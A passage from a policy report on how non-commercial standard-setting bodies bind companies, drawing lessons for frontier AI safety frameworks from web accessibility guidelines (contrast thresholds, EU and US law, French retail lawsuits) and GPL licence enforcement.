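# Lessons from non-commercial standard-setting bodies for frontier AI safety norms

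## What does it mean for an outside body's norm to bind a company?

A standard-setting body writes rules that other organisations use for their products or practices. Many belong to the industry they write for, but others sell nothing in it. Web engineers and disability advocates wrote the guidelines for accessible websites, volunteer programmers wrote licences that now cover a great deal of the world's software, and biologists wrote laboratory safety rules that later extended to biotechnology firms. Companies complied with some of these rules at real expense and ignored others. Which rules companies followed, and why, is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable models write most of their own safety rules while outside groups try to write stricter ones.

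### Norms, standards and the bodies that write them

A norm is a shared rule of conduct, written or unwritten, whether or not the law backs it. Boarding a bus in order of arrival is an unwritten norm. A standard is a written technical norm, precise enough that someone can judge whether a product or practice meets it. A sheet of A4 paper, for example, must measure 210 by 297 millimetres, which anyone can check with a ruler. A code of conduct is also written, but usually in looser terms. If a youth football club asks parents to treat the referee with respect, two parents may honestly disagree over whether a particular shout broke the code. A licence is a permission with conditions attached. For example, a photographer may let a magazine print a picture only if the photographer's name appears beside it. A law is a rule that the state makes and enforces, such as a speed limit.

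The official international definition of "standard" is narrower. It covers only a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", wording that the Croatian standards body HZN reproduces in *Concepts, terms, definitions*. This would exclude a rule that a new nonprofit drafts on its own, however exact. Standards also differ in what they regulate. A process standard sets the steps a company must take, such as testing every batch of paint for lead, while an outcome standard sets the result, such as a maximum amount of lead in the tin.

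A non-commercial standard-setting body is an organisation or coalition that writes norms for a market in which it does not compete. Few are free of commercial influence, since companies pay them membership fees, lend engineers to their drafting committees and sometimes vote on the text. Industry leads the decisions in most organisations that set international standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each national delegation an equal vote, but it also sells copies of its standards, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them behind a paywall. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends a good deal on who pays for the drafting and who can block the result.

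### Three tests

An outside body's norm binds a company when it makes the company take on a cost it would otherwise have avoided, because outsiders can detect a breach and a breach would hurt the company. The harm could be a fine, a lost contract or a scandal that drives customers away.

The hardest of these to establish is that the company would have acted differently without the norm, because companies often adopt rules that suit them. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023), a workshop report on what AI can learn from standards in other industries, describes LEED, a rating standard for environmentally sound buildings that the nonprofit U.S. Green Building Council manages. No regulation required LEED when it began. Property developers adopted it to show that their buildings met a high standard, and because efficient buildings save money over time. LEED does not bind a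 developer that would have put in the same insulation anyway, even though the developer complies with it. The report concedes that these commercial motives, and public pressure that already existed, make it difficult to work out what the standard itself changed.

A company can endorse a norm that does not bind it. Suppose a parents' charity publishes a rule that makers of baby monitors should encrypt the video and fix security flaws promptly. A manufacturer signs and prints the charity's logo on its boxes. It already encrypts the video, so that half of the rule requires no change. The rule doesn't define "promptly", and only the manufacturer knows when customers reported a flaw, so nobody else can tell whether a repair was late. Even if a late repair became public, the charity would have no right to withdraw its logo.

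Now suppose that the charity changes "promptly" to "within 30 days", opens a public register of reported flaws, and persuades the largest retailer of baby goods to drop any monitor whose maker misses the deadline. The manufacturer then has to hire an engineer it would rather not pay for, even if its opinion of the rule hasn't changed.

Recent pledges by AI companies look more like the first version of the charity's rule than the second. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts policy conferences. The signatories pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Their wording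 about design also gives an outsider little to measure. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, describes voluntary commitments on independent audits and internal controls that six companies had signed with the White House that September. Those commitments now have deadlines. Partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and independent committees to review compliance are due by 31 January 2027. An outsider can check whether a company meets these deadlines, but LaCasse found no known consequence for missing one, so the third test remains unmet.

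A norm that passes all three tests can still bind companies to a useless routine. Narayanan and colleagues point out that companies may widely adopt a lenient standard without much improvement in outcomes, and that few may adopt a very strict one.

### Where the force comes from

An organisation that cannot legislate needs some other leverage to bind a company to its norm. It has leverage if a legislature or regulator requires companies to comply, or if it owns something, usually a copyright, that companies may use only on its terms. Leverage can also come from control of something else the company needs. A funder can withhold money, a large customer can refuse to buy, and a journal or researcher can decide what to publish and when. Public exposure works when people who learn of a breach think less of the company and act on it.

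These sources often work together. US federal regulations frequently require compliance with standards that private bodies wrote. This is called incorporation by reference, and it makes a voluntary document compulsory without changing its text. But the private body keeps its copyright, and Narayanan and colleagues note that a small firm may have to pay hundreds of dollars to read a rule it must obey. LEED gained some of its force through purchasing, because government made it a baseline requirement for building and renovating its own facilities.

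Exposure takes fewer resources than any other way of giving a norm force, and it is probably the easiest to overrate. Narayanan and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, as a success for "naming and shaming". Three times a year, it publishes lists of countries that enforce those rules weakly. Of 98 countries that had appeared on the lists, 72 had reformed enough to come off. That is a good record, but shame was only part of the pressure, because a place on the black list also prompts member states to apply stricter checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to the country concerned. The lists are also aimed at governments, and a company with loyal customers might ignore a bad mention that a finance ministry could not.

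### Four norms from outside the market

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to build websites that people with disabilities can use, for instance by giving images a text description that software can read aloud. Their publisher, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a membership organisation that develops technical web standards. Regulators in the United States and Europe have since based legal duties on the guidelines.

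Open-source licences let anyone use, change and share a program on conditions its programmers choose. Some include a copyleft condition, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code (the form people can read and edit) under the same terms.

Biosafety codes for genetic engineering date from the 1970s, when biologists and the public agencies that funded them agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. The rules got their force from that funding, which companies mostly did not receive. Under later norms, firms that make DNA to order are expected to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous.

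Security researchers developed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the vendor before publishing it. Many finders set a disclosure deadline, the date on which they will publish whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

Each of these norms relies on a different mix of law, property, control and exposure. Scholars of private regulation have general theories about when such mixes work.

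### Frontier labs and the rules they write for themselves

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially what a malicious person could do with its help. In one kind, called an uplift trial, testers compare how well novices perform a task relevant to biological weapons with and without the model. Such a test can miss an ability if the testers do not try hard enough to draw it out.

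A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit outside the labs that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies had promised to publish one by the end of 2025, and twelve had done so.

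Most of these documents centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab must add protections. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR analysed, sets one threshold at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release a model beyond that point until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds of some kind, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for revision.

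That last provision shows why it matters who writes a rule. A company that writes its own rule decides how burdensome it will be and, in OpenAI's case, what counts as sufficient. It can also change the rule when it becomes more burdensome. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be retrieved. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision and found that 64% did not clearly appear there. Weakenings were missing more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52%. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the overall figure drops to 30%, so the amount of concealment depends heavily on how much detail a reader may fairly expect. The exact percentages should be treated with some care, because a language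 model did the first round of coding and Zhu checked the disputed cases without a second human coder.

When one lab lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

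The law has begun to fill some of these gaps. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to publish a justification within thirty days of any material change. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office. A lab that breaks its own framework may therefore face a legal penalty in California, but it still decides what the framework says. Zhu complains that neither regime requires a lab to list what it changed.

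The labs' expertise is a stronger reason to consult them about a rule than to let them relax it later. They know their systems best, and Narayanan and colleagues argue that standard-setters should draw on that expertise. An outsider with poor access to the models could easily write a test that measures the wrong thing, so there is a case for letting the labs write the rules themselves. Three of them plan to pool their knowledge in their own standards body, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

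### What an earlier study of other industries concluded

*Repurposing the Wheel* came out of five workshop sessions between July and October 2022. Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), invited speakers to explain how standards had developed in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. The participants came from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and most had worked on AI.

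Narayanan and colleagues drew six conclusions. AI risk assessors should look at how systems depend on one another. Testers should apply stricter tests where the risk is higher and repeat them as systems change. Smaller firms need help with compliance. Independent organisations can make standards easier to write, use and check. Governance can sometimes work without regulation. Standard-setters should coordinate with one another and regularly check whether their standards have any effect. Narayanan and colleagues also made eleven recommendations, most of them for US government agencies, and proposed that the G7 countries discuss an equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force for AI.

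The case studies are more useful than these general conclusions. When regulators gave large banks a permitted range for their debt, the banks typically chose the riskiest end because it was the most profitable. Anyone who writes a range into a standard should expect the same. In medical devices, US rules let a manufacturer skip full testing if a new product closely resembles an approved one. After a series of small changes, each harmless on its own, the product on sale may differ greatly from the one originally tested. The same loophole would be wider for AI developers, because they modify their models constantly and a small change can have effects that nobody predicted. The report also warns that unless someone supervises certifiers, the firms that check compliance for a fee, companies can shop around for the most lenient one.

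The workshops provide limited evidence about what makes a norm bind. The organisers did not compare successful standards with failed ones. Two of the five cases, workplace safety and medical devices, concern federal agencies with legal powers, so they reveal little about groups without such powers. Green building is the closest case to an outside body writing norms for AI companies, and it shows a trade-off between speed and legal force. The Green Building Council could update LEED quickly because it worked outside the regulatory process, but for the same reason it could not compel private developers to use it. The US workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, but companies then had to obey it.

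## How did web accessibility guidelines become legal duties, and have companies met them?

Blind people usually read web pages through a screen reader, a program that speaks the text aloud or sends it to a braille display. It works well only if the page's developer has labelled its parts. If a shop's "Buy" button is a picture with no text behind it, a blind customer may hear only "button" or a file name. People who see poorly, cannot hear or cannot use a mouse meet other barriers. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out requirements for removing all these barriers. When the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first version in 1999, most companies could ignore it without penalty. Since June 2025, all but the smallest companies that sell to consumers online in the European Union have had a legal duty based on WCAG. Nearly all popular websites still fail some part of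 the guidelines.

### Who writes the guidelines

Gregg Vanderheiden, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compiled the first set of web accessibility guidelines in January 1995, and within a few years various authors and organisations had published more than 38 others. The Wisconsin group merged them into one document, and the W3C used the 1998 edition as its starting point for WCAG 1.0. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had founded the W3C in 1994, and the browser makers whose products would have to work with accessible pages were already members.

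Members' fees pay for much of the W3C's work. The fees depend on a member's revenue and country, and range from a few thousand dollars a year for a small organisation to tens of thousands for a large company. American and European government grants helped to launch the accessibility programme in 1997, alongside contributions from companies such as IBM and Microsoft. A good part of the W3C's income comes from companies that sell websites or browsers, though the W3C sells neither.

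Those companies also sit on the committee that drafts the guidelines, the W3C's *Accessibility Guidelines Working Group*. In April 2026 the group listed 275 participants from 64 organisations, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Adobe, SAP, banks, a pharmacy chain and the New York Times. It also included the British government, Taiwan's digital ministry, the Library of Congress, several universities, and groups that work for disabled readers, such as the DAISY Consortium, which develops formats for accessible books. Seventy participants were invited experts, whom the W3C admits for their knowledge and who need not work for a paying member.

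Some companies on the list gain from strict rules. Deque, Level Access, Siteimprove and TetraLogical sell accessibility tests, software or advice, so a guideline with legal force brings them customers. Their presence may offset that of companies that would have to pay for repairs, but nothing in the process guarantees a balance.

A draft becomes a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard, only after several rounds of public comment and evidence that people can implement it. The working group decides by consensus, which the W3C defines as substantial support with no sustained objection. A member that still disagrees can file a formal objection, which goes to a panel outside the group. A determined company can therefore delay the text but not dictate it.

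The W3C's process for writing accessibility guidelines is slow. WCAG 2.0 took almost eight years to go from its first published proposal, in January 2001, to a Recommendation, in December 2008. In April 2006 the W3C issued what it meant to be the last draft for comment, but it then had to make so many changes that it went back a stage and issued a second "last call" in December 2007. A group of independent developers called the WCAG Samurai published their own corrections to version 1.0 ten months before version 2.0 became a Recommendation.

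### From "sufficient contrast" to 4.5 to 1

The rules became more precise over those eight years. The 1999 guidelines asked designers for "sufficient contrast" between text and background, which was as open to interpretation as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently" minimise a risk. WCAG 2.0 replaced the phrase with a number, in one of its 61 testable "success criteria".

The contrast criterion compares the luminance of two colours, meaning how much light each gives off, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, the contrast ratio is

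(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

The 0.05 allows for stray light reflected from the screen. Black on white has the highest possible ratio, 1.05/0.05, or 21 to 1. Ordinary text must reach at least 4.5 to 1, and large text 3 to 1. The W3C took the 3 from older display standards for people with normal sight. It multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for the contrast sensitivity lost with moderately poor vision, which is typical of people around 80.

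Text in the grey #777777 fails the contrast test on a white background. Each pair of digits gives the strength of red, green or blue on a scale from 0 to 255, in base 16, so 77 means 119. To find the luminance, a tester divides 119 by 255 to get 0.4667, adds 0.055, divides by 1.055 and raises the result to the power 2.4, which gives 0.1845. Other colours also require a weighted average of red, green and blue, but in a grey all three are equal. The tester then adds 0.05 to the luminance of both white, which is 1, and the grey. The ratio is 1.05/0.2345, or about 4.48, and the text fails because the W3C does not allow rounding up to 4.5.

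The next darker grey, #767676, has a strength of 118 and a luminance of 0.1812. It passes, with a ratio of 1.05/0.2312, or about 4.54. Hardly anyone could see the difference between these greys. Any cut-off would be arbitrary at that scale, but a designer, a regulator and a hostile lawyer will all get the same answer from this one. The criterion is also an outcome standard, so the designer still chooses the colours.

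Other criteria need human judgement. For example, an image must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image. Software can detect whether the text exists but often cannot determine whether it serves that purpose. WebAIM (2025), a nonprofit group at Utah State University that scans popular websites every year, found that 13.4% of images with alternative text had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image", "blank" or the file name.

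WCAG sorts its criteria into three levels, A, AA and AAA, from least to most demanding. Lawmakers have mostly chosen AA. To conform at that level under version 2.1, which the W3C published in 2018, a page must meet every one of the 50 A and AA criteria that applies to it. A page that fails even one does not conform, and this rule cost a French supermarket chain money.

### Public purchasing and European law

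Governments first applied the guidelines to the technology they bought. In 1998 the US Congress strengthened Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy, build and use technology accessible to disabled people. The Access Board, a small federal agency, wrote the technical rules in 2000 and drew on WCAG 1.0 for the website rules. In January 2017 it replaced the website rules with the 38 Level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0 and gave agencies a year to comply. The old rules already covered 22 of those criteria in substance.

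Section 508 places the duty on federal agencies, so it affects software companies only as a condition of sale. Companies that bid for federal contracts usually fill in a form that rates their product against each criterion. This puts pressure on firms like Microsoft, whose office software the government buys in bulk, but not on retailers such as shoe shops. The pressure also depends on agencies checking what sellers write about their own products.

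Europe also began with purchasing. The European Commission asked the EU's three official standards organisations for a common accessibility standard that public buyers could cite. The organisations published it in 2014 as EN 301 549, using the A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0 for web pages. A 2016 directive then required public bodies to make their own websites and apps accessible, and in 2018 the Commission updated the reference from WCAG 2.0 to WCAG 2.1.

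The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU directive, extended the duty to private companies from 28 June 2025. It covers a list of consumer products and services, including online shops. The Act sets broad requirements for websites, which must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. WCAG 2.0 groups its criteria under the same four principles, so the Act uses the W3C's vocabulary even in its general requirements.

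As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains, the Act leaves technical matters to standards, and a company that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement (the "presumption of conformity"). A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the Act. Few would take on that burden when EN 301 549 is available, so a voluntary standard becomes the ordinary way to comply.

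The presumption applies only to a version that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal for that law. In June 2026, Taylor Wessing expected a revised version, covering the whole Act and referring to WCAG 2.2, to appear there in the third quarter. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, dates the move to WCAG 2.2 to September, but a timeline in the same article gives 2026 or 2027.

The Act exempts service providers with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A larger company need not meet a requirement that would change the basic nature of its service or impose a disproportionate burden, if it documents the reasons. According to the French firm LPALaw (2026), anything on the market before June 2025 may stay in use until June 2030 without meeting the requirements, unless it is substantially modified.

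The W3C had no power over any of these decisions, but it could offer lawmakers a text that was free to read, had stable, numbered versions, and was written with help from the largest technology companies. Those qualities probably made adoption easier. The W3C's name alone was not enough to get a standard adopted, as its failed Do Not Track standard showed.

### The American rule for governments and the suits against businesses

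The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids discrimination by state and local governments (Title II) and by businesses open to the public (Title III). Congress passed it before most people had heard of the web, and it contains no technical standard for websites. The US Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts the government's slow effort to set one. In 2010 the Department announced that it was considering rules for both governments and businesses. It separated the two efforts in 2015, sought more comments on the rule for governments in 2016, and withdrew the project in 2017. It revived the rule for governments in 2023 and issued a final version in April 2024, which adopted WCAG 2.1 at level AA, but there is no equivalent rule for businesses.

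The 2024 rule still affects some companies, because it covers websites and apps that a government provides through contractors. For example, a firm that runs a city's parking payments must make its app accessible to keep the city as a client.

Governments serving at least 50,000 people were to comply by 24 April 2026, and smaller ones a year later. Four days before the first deadline, the Department postponed both by a year, to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. It did not ask for comments beforehand, saying there was no time. Associations of universities and schools had complained about the cost and the shortage of skilled staff. The Department agreed that it had overestimated what public bodies could do, and added that generative AI could not yet repair inaccessible material reliably at scale. It argued that without a delay, residents could sue governments that had no realistic chance of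 complying.

Disability groups objected that the rule had already been considered for fourteen years and that a delay would penalise the institutions that had prepared. The Department answered that the time spent on a rule does not affect whether anyone can meet its deadline. That is partly fair, but cities and universities had known since 2010 that a rule was likely, and many of them published more inaccessible documents in the years that followed. The Department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion over ten years, but could not estimate what disabled people would lose.

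The rule adopts the text of WCAG 2.1 as it stood in June 2018. That text does not change, but each criterion in it links to explanatory pages that the W3C keeps updating. One of the Department's complaints was that these pages "alter the requirements" without notice. The legal objection looks weak, because the W3C treats the pages as advice that adds no requirements. The practical objection is stronger, because a city employee who opens the official 2018 text finds a banner calling it outdated, and some of the links lead to a page about WCAG 2.2. The Department has said that it may propose changes to the substance of the rule before the new dates arrive.

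Pressure on private businesses to comply comes from lawsuits. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 because he could not order a pizza through its website or app with a screen reader. Domino's argued that it was unfair to hold a company liable when the government had never told it which technical standard to meet, and the trial judge dismissed the case in 2017. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal in January 2019. It held that the ADA covered the website and app because they connected customers to physical restaurants, and that the Act itself had given Domino's fair notice of its duty to serve disabled people. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. In 2021 the trial judge found that the website violated the law and ordered Domino's to make it comply with WCAG 2.0.

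WCAG came into *Robles v. Domino's* as a remedy, since no regulation required it. A court that finds a website inaccessible has to order something specific, and the guidelines are the obvious choice. WCAG's status in other courts has been less settled. In a 2017 case against the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie, a Florida judge described WCAG as an industry standard, but an appeals court later vacated the judgment, so lawyers can no longer rely on it. Plaintiffs now file thousands of website suits a year under the ADA and state laws. Under the ADA, a private plaintiff can win a court order and legal fees but no damages. Most cases settle, and the public record seldom shows whether the website became more accessible.

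### What a million home pages show

Since February 2019, WebAIM has used its WAVE software each year to check the home pages of about a million of the most popular websites for errors that are very likely to breach WCAG at level A or AA. Yearly results compiled by Ott, a web designer, show that WAVE detected at least one error on 97.8% of pages in 2019 and 98.1% in 2020. The figure then fell every year to 94.8% in 2025, before rising to 95.9% in 2026, the same as in 2024. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. WebAIM (2026) concluded that the web had become less accessible over that year.

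The most common failure is low contrast. In 2025 WebAIM found text below the contrast threshold on 79.1% of home pages, with about 30 instances on the average page. Missing text for images came second, at 55.5%. Six types of error made up 96% of everything that WAVE detected. It is likely that the people who build websites seldom check for these errors and that, for most of these years, companies that didn't check faced few consequences. Vague rules and hard engineering cannot explain most of the failures, because these errors are mostly easy to find and fix. A designer can often correct poor contrast, for example, by changing one colour code.

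The failure percentages count a page with a single low-contrast caption the same as one that a blind person cannot use at all. In 2025, 23.4% of home pages had five or fewer detected errors. WebAIM noticed that pages with few errors had been improving while those with many got worse, which the percentages do not show. The average home page also had 61% more elements in 2025 than six years earlier, which gave designers more opportunities for error.

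In other respects the scans are too lenient. WAVE cannot detect that the description of a red coat in a photograph calls it blue, or that a video's captions are nonsense. WebAIM tests only home pages, so it misses problems deeper in a site, such as a payment form that does not respond to the keyboard. WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible, so the true rate of full conformance must be lower than the 5.2% that passed in 2025.

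It is harder to establish whether legal duties improve accessibility. In 2025, the 1,967 home pages with .gov addresses, which only American public bodies can use, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 51 for all pages and 71.2 for shopping pages. By then, Section 508 had applied to federal agencies for more than twenty years, while most online shops had faced no explicit technical standard. The law may explain the difference in errors, but these averages alone don't prove it.

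The figures do not prove that legal duties explain the difference, because government pages differ from shopping pages in other ways that affect the error count. A tax office's home page does not have many product photographs and special offers. It also rarely carries advertising, and WebAIM found that pages using almost any of the popular advertising systems had more errors than average. Many .gov addresses belong to towns and counties, for which the WCAG rule had not yet taken effect. WebAIM also scanned different organisations at a single point in time. To isolate the effect of a law, a researcher would need to follow the same sites before and after it applied, and compare them with similar sites that it did not cover.

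The European Accessibility Act, which came into force for online shops between the 2025 and 2026 scans, allows a rough test of that kind. Shopping pages averaged 71 errors in 2026 (Retail Focus, 2026), almost the same as the year before, while the average for all pages rose by a tenth. The Act may have kept shopping pages from getting worse as other pages did. But many of the shops in WebAIM's global sample have no European customers, and shopping pages still had the most errors of any sector.

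StoreA11y's *Accessibility of French online shops* (2026), a more focused scan dated 30 November, covers 537 shops with French addresses and up to five pages of each, including the basket. Every shop had detectable errors. The median shop had 174, and 82% had at least one that could block a purchase. The Act also requires shops to publish a statement on their accessibility, and 91% had not done so. StoreA11y sells accessibility scans, which gives it a reason to find problems, and some of the shops may be small enough to be exempt. But a missing statement is not a matter of interpretation, and publishing one costs far less than repairing a website.

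### Auchan and Carrefour

European authorities have mostly started gently. In Germany, a joint office of the federal states began work in September 2025 and uses software to screen websites. Taylor Wessing reports that businesses that had admitted partial non-compliance were among the first the office questioned, so companies that disclose faults may be examined sooner than those that don't. Dutch and Swedish regulators have begun reviews. Italy gives companies time to fix faults before penalising them. In France, the consumer protection authority has started checking shopping sites, and Deboisière (2026), in *Accessibilité numérique*, expects the first results in early 2027.

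Disability associations moved faster, and in July 2025 two of them put four French retailers, Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, on notice that blind customers could not use their online shops. The associations asked the courts for urgent orders that November. Two judges ruled within a month of each other in 2026 and reached opposite results.

The court in Lille dismissed the claim against Auchan in early May, although it accepted that the site was not accessible to visually impaired people. Wilson writes that disabled testers had assessed the site under thirteen headings and that it failed nine. The decision depended on the size of the company. As the law firm BCLP explains, France had two overlapping laws. A disability law of 2005, which parliament extended to private companies in 2018, applies only to those with a turnover of at least €250 million. The law of 2023 that put the European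 Act into the French Consumer Code has a threshold of €2 million, but under the opening words of the relevant article, it applies "without prejudice" to the older law.

The Lille judge read those words as keeping the €250 million threshold in force. The defendant, the Auchan subsidiary that runs the online shop, was therefore exempt, since Wilson puts its turnover between €140 million and €190 million. Its parent group is many times larger. On this reading, a big retailer could avoid the law by placing its website in a small enough company, and the European threshold would have very little effect in France.

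Carrefour could not use that argument, because its French company was far above both thresholds and did not dispute that the law applied. It relied on its own audit, which had found the site 71.21% conformant under the RGAA, the French government's method for testing against EN 301 549. According to Wilson, the score had been about half that three years earlier. Carrefour also pointed out that an online supermarket changes every day, which makes it hard to keep every page accessible. It proposed that the court ask whether disabled people could use the service in practice.

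The court in Caen rejected all of this on 4 June. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, the order requires a separate assessment against each criterion and holds that a shopping site "cannot be merely a little accessible". Carrefour, more than the court, focused on whether people could use the site, although Wilson reads the decision as depending on that. The judge gave the company six months to make its website and app fully accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day after that. The associations received €10,000 in provisional damages. The judge refused their request to shut the site until Carrefour repaired it, finding this disproportionate because it would have deprived all the other customers of the service.

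A score of 71% means that the audited pages met 71% of the applicable criteria, but a single failure at the payment stage can still stop a blind customer from buying anything. That is a good reason for the court to be strict, though Carrefour's objection also has some force. If nearly every large website has detectable errors on any given day, a duty of complete conformance puts nearly every large company in breach, and those who sue choose which companies are held to account.

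The penalties are small for a company of Carrefour's size. A full year of them would come to €182,500, which the group takes in every minute or two on annual sales of more than €80 billion. A French judge can raise a penalty that fails to work, and the publicity may worry Carrefour more than the money. Its score improved before the ruling, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement had already had some effect, though nobody outside the company can say how much of the work Carrefour would have done anyway.

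Carrefour's six months to comply ended on 4 December 2026, counted from the date of the order. As of 5 December, there were no known reports that it had fully complied or that anyone had asked to collect the penalty. According to Silktide (2026), which sells website testing software, Carrefour planned to reach 100% compliance by the end of the year. If it does so on 31 December, it will be 27 days late and owe €13,500. The company had reserved the right to appeal, but no appeal is known.

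The associations have appealed against the Auchan decision to the court in Douai, which had not ruled by mid-November. The judges there will decide whether the European Act applies to French companies with a turnover between €2 million and €250 million. Carrefour's case cannot settle that question, as Silktide notes, because Carrefour would have been covered under either law. E.Leclerc and Picard also have turnovers above €250 million, so their cases will probably depend on how accessible their websites are.

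## How does a licence written by volunteers bind a corporation?

The W3C needed legislatures and courts to give its guidelines force. Programmers start with more leverage, because copyright law gives a program's author control over copying it as soon as it is written. Richard Stallman, an American programmer who wanted all users to be free to change the software they ran, used that control to bind companies. He wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL), which his nonprofit, the Free Software Foundation, first published in 1989. Version 2 (GPLv2) followed in June 1991. A year later Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, applied it to Linux.

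By 2020 an estimated 20,000 people or more had contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*. Many of them worked for companies, so "volunteers" describes the early free-software movement better than today's Linux developers. Linux now runs inside products whose makers have no particular interest in free software, such as Samsung and Roku televisions (Gloor, 2026, *Open-Source Software Is Already Running Your TV, Router, And Car*).

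### Permission with conditions

A company that copies someone else's program without permission infringes copyright. The GPL gives everyone permission in advance and free of charge, but attaches conditions to distribution. Anyone may run the program, or change it for private use, without conditions. A company that distributes copies must include the licence and make the source code available. The copyleft condition extends these requirements to modified versions. Under GPLv2, a company that breaks the conditions automatically loses its permission, and each copy it distributes afterwards infringes copyright.

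Nobody signs the GPL, and a company is free to reject it, but then it has no right to distribute the program. This makes it awkward for a company accused of a breach to argue that the licence is invalid, because if it succeeds, it has shown that it had no permission at all. A company can abandon a voluntary pledge and keep selling its product, but to abandon the GPL it has to remove the GPL software from the product.

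A licence's force depends on whether its terms are conditions or promises (“covenants” in American law). Suppose a photographer lets a magazine print a picture with a credit. If the credit is a condition, a magazine that omits it has printed the picture without permission. If the credit is only a promise, the magazine had permission but owes the photographer for any loss the omission caused, which may be hard to prove. If programmers give their software away, a court might put their loss from a broken promise at zero.

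### A router sold without source code

Suppose a company sells a home router for €50. The router runs Linux and BusyBox, a bundle of small utilities common in such devices. Both are licensed under GPLv2. The router also runs a settings program that the company wrote. The company has altered Linux to work with the router's radio chip. Buyers get the router, a cable and a leaflet that doesn't mention source code.

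The company must provide the source code of BusyBox and Linux, including its own alterations. According to PPC Land, the company can supply the code with the router or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it on request. The code must be complete, including the scripts that control compilation and installation, so that a programmer can turn it into working software. The company may keep its settings program secret if that is a separate program that merely runs on Linux, but not if the company built it from BusyBox code. Developers and lawyers have argued for decades about harder cases in between, such as a driver that loads into the kernel.

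If the company ships the source code with the router, it owes the code only to the people who receive the router, but a written offer to supply it must be open to anyone. But on the traditional view only a copyright owner can sue, so a buyer whose request goes unanswered can do little except tell the programmers and hope that one of them acts.

The company's largest risk is probably a halt to sales. A German court can order one within weeks, and if the company has 20,000 routers worth €1 million in a warehouse, it cannot sell them until it complies. In the United States, an owner who registered the copyright in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Courts award these damages per program, however many routers are involved, so Linux and BusyBox together would cost the company at most $300,000 in statutory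 damages. The owners could instead claim their actual losses and the company's profits from the infringement, but these are harder to prove.

The company may have broken the licence without knowing it. Makers of cheap electronics often buy chips with the software already loaded. If the supplier never passes on the source code, the manufacturer has nothing to publish but is still liable. Some router makers have taken steps to avoid this. Gloor notes that TP-Link, for example, runs a web page where anyone can download the GPL code in its products. However, a download page does not prove that the code is complete.

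A German dispute closely resembled this example. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports free-software projects and enforces their licences, paid for a buyer's lawsuit against the router maker AVM. The Conservancy's *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) reports that users became able to repair and reinstall the software, and that AVM chose not to appeal.

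### The licence in court

Harald Welte, a German programmer, brought the first case that showed the mechanism working. Sitecom was selling a wireless router that contained network software Welte had helped to write, but it did not supply the source code or the licence text. In April 2004 a Munich court ordered Sitecom to stop distributing the software until it complied with the GPL, and confirmed the order in May. The judges held that the GPL's conditions were valid under German law. They added that if the conditions had been invalid, Sitecom would have had no licence to distribute the software.

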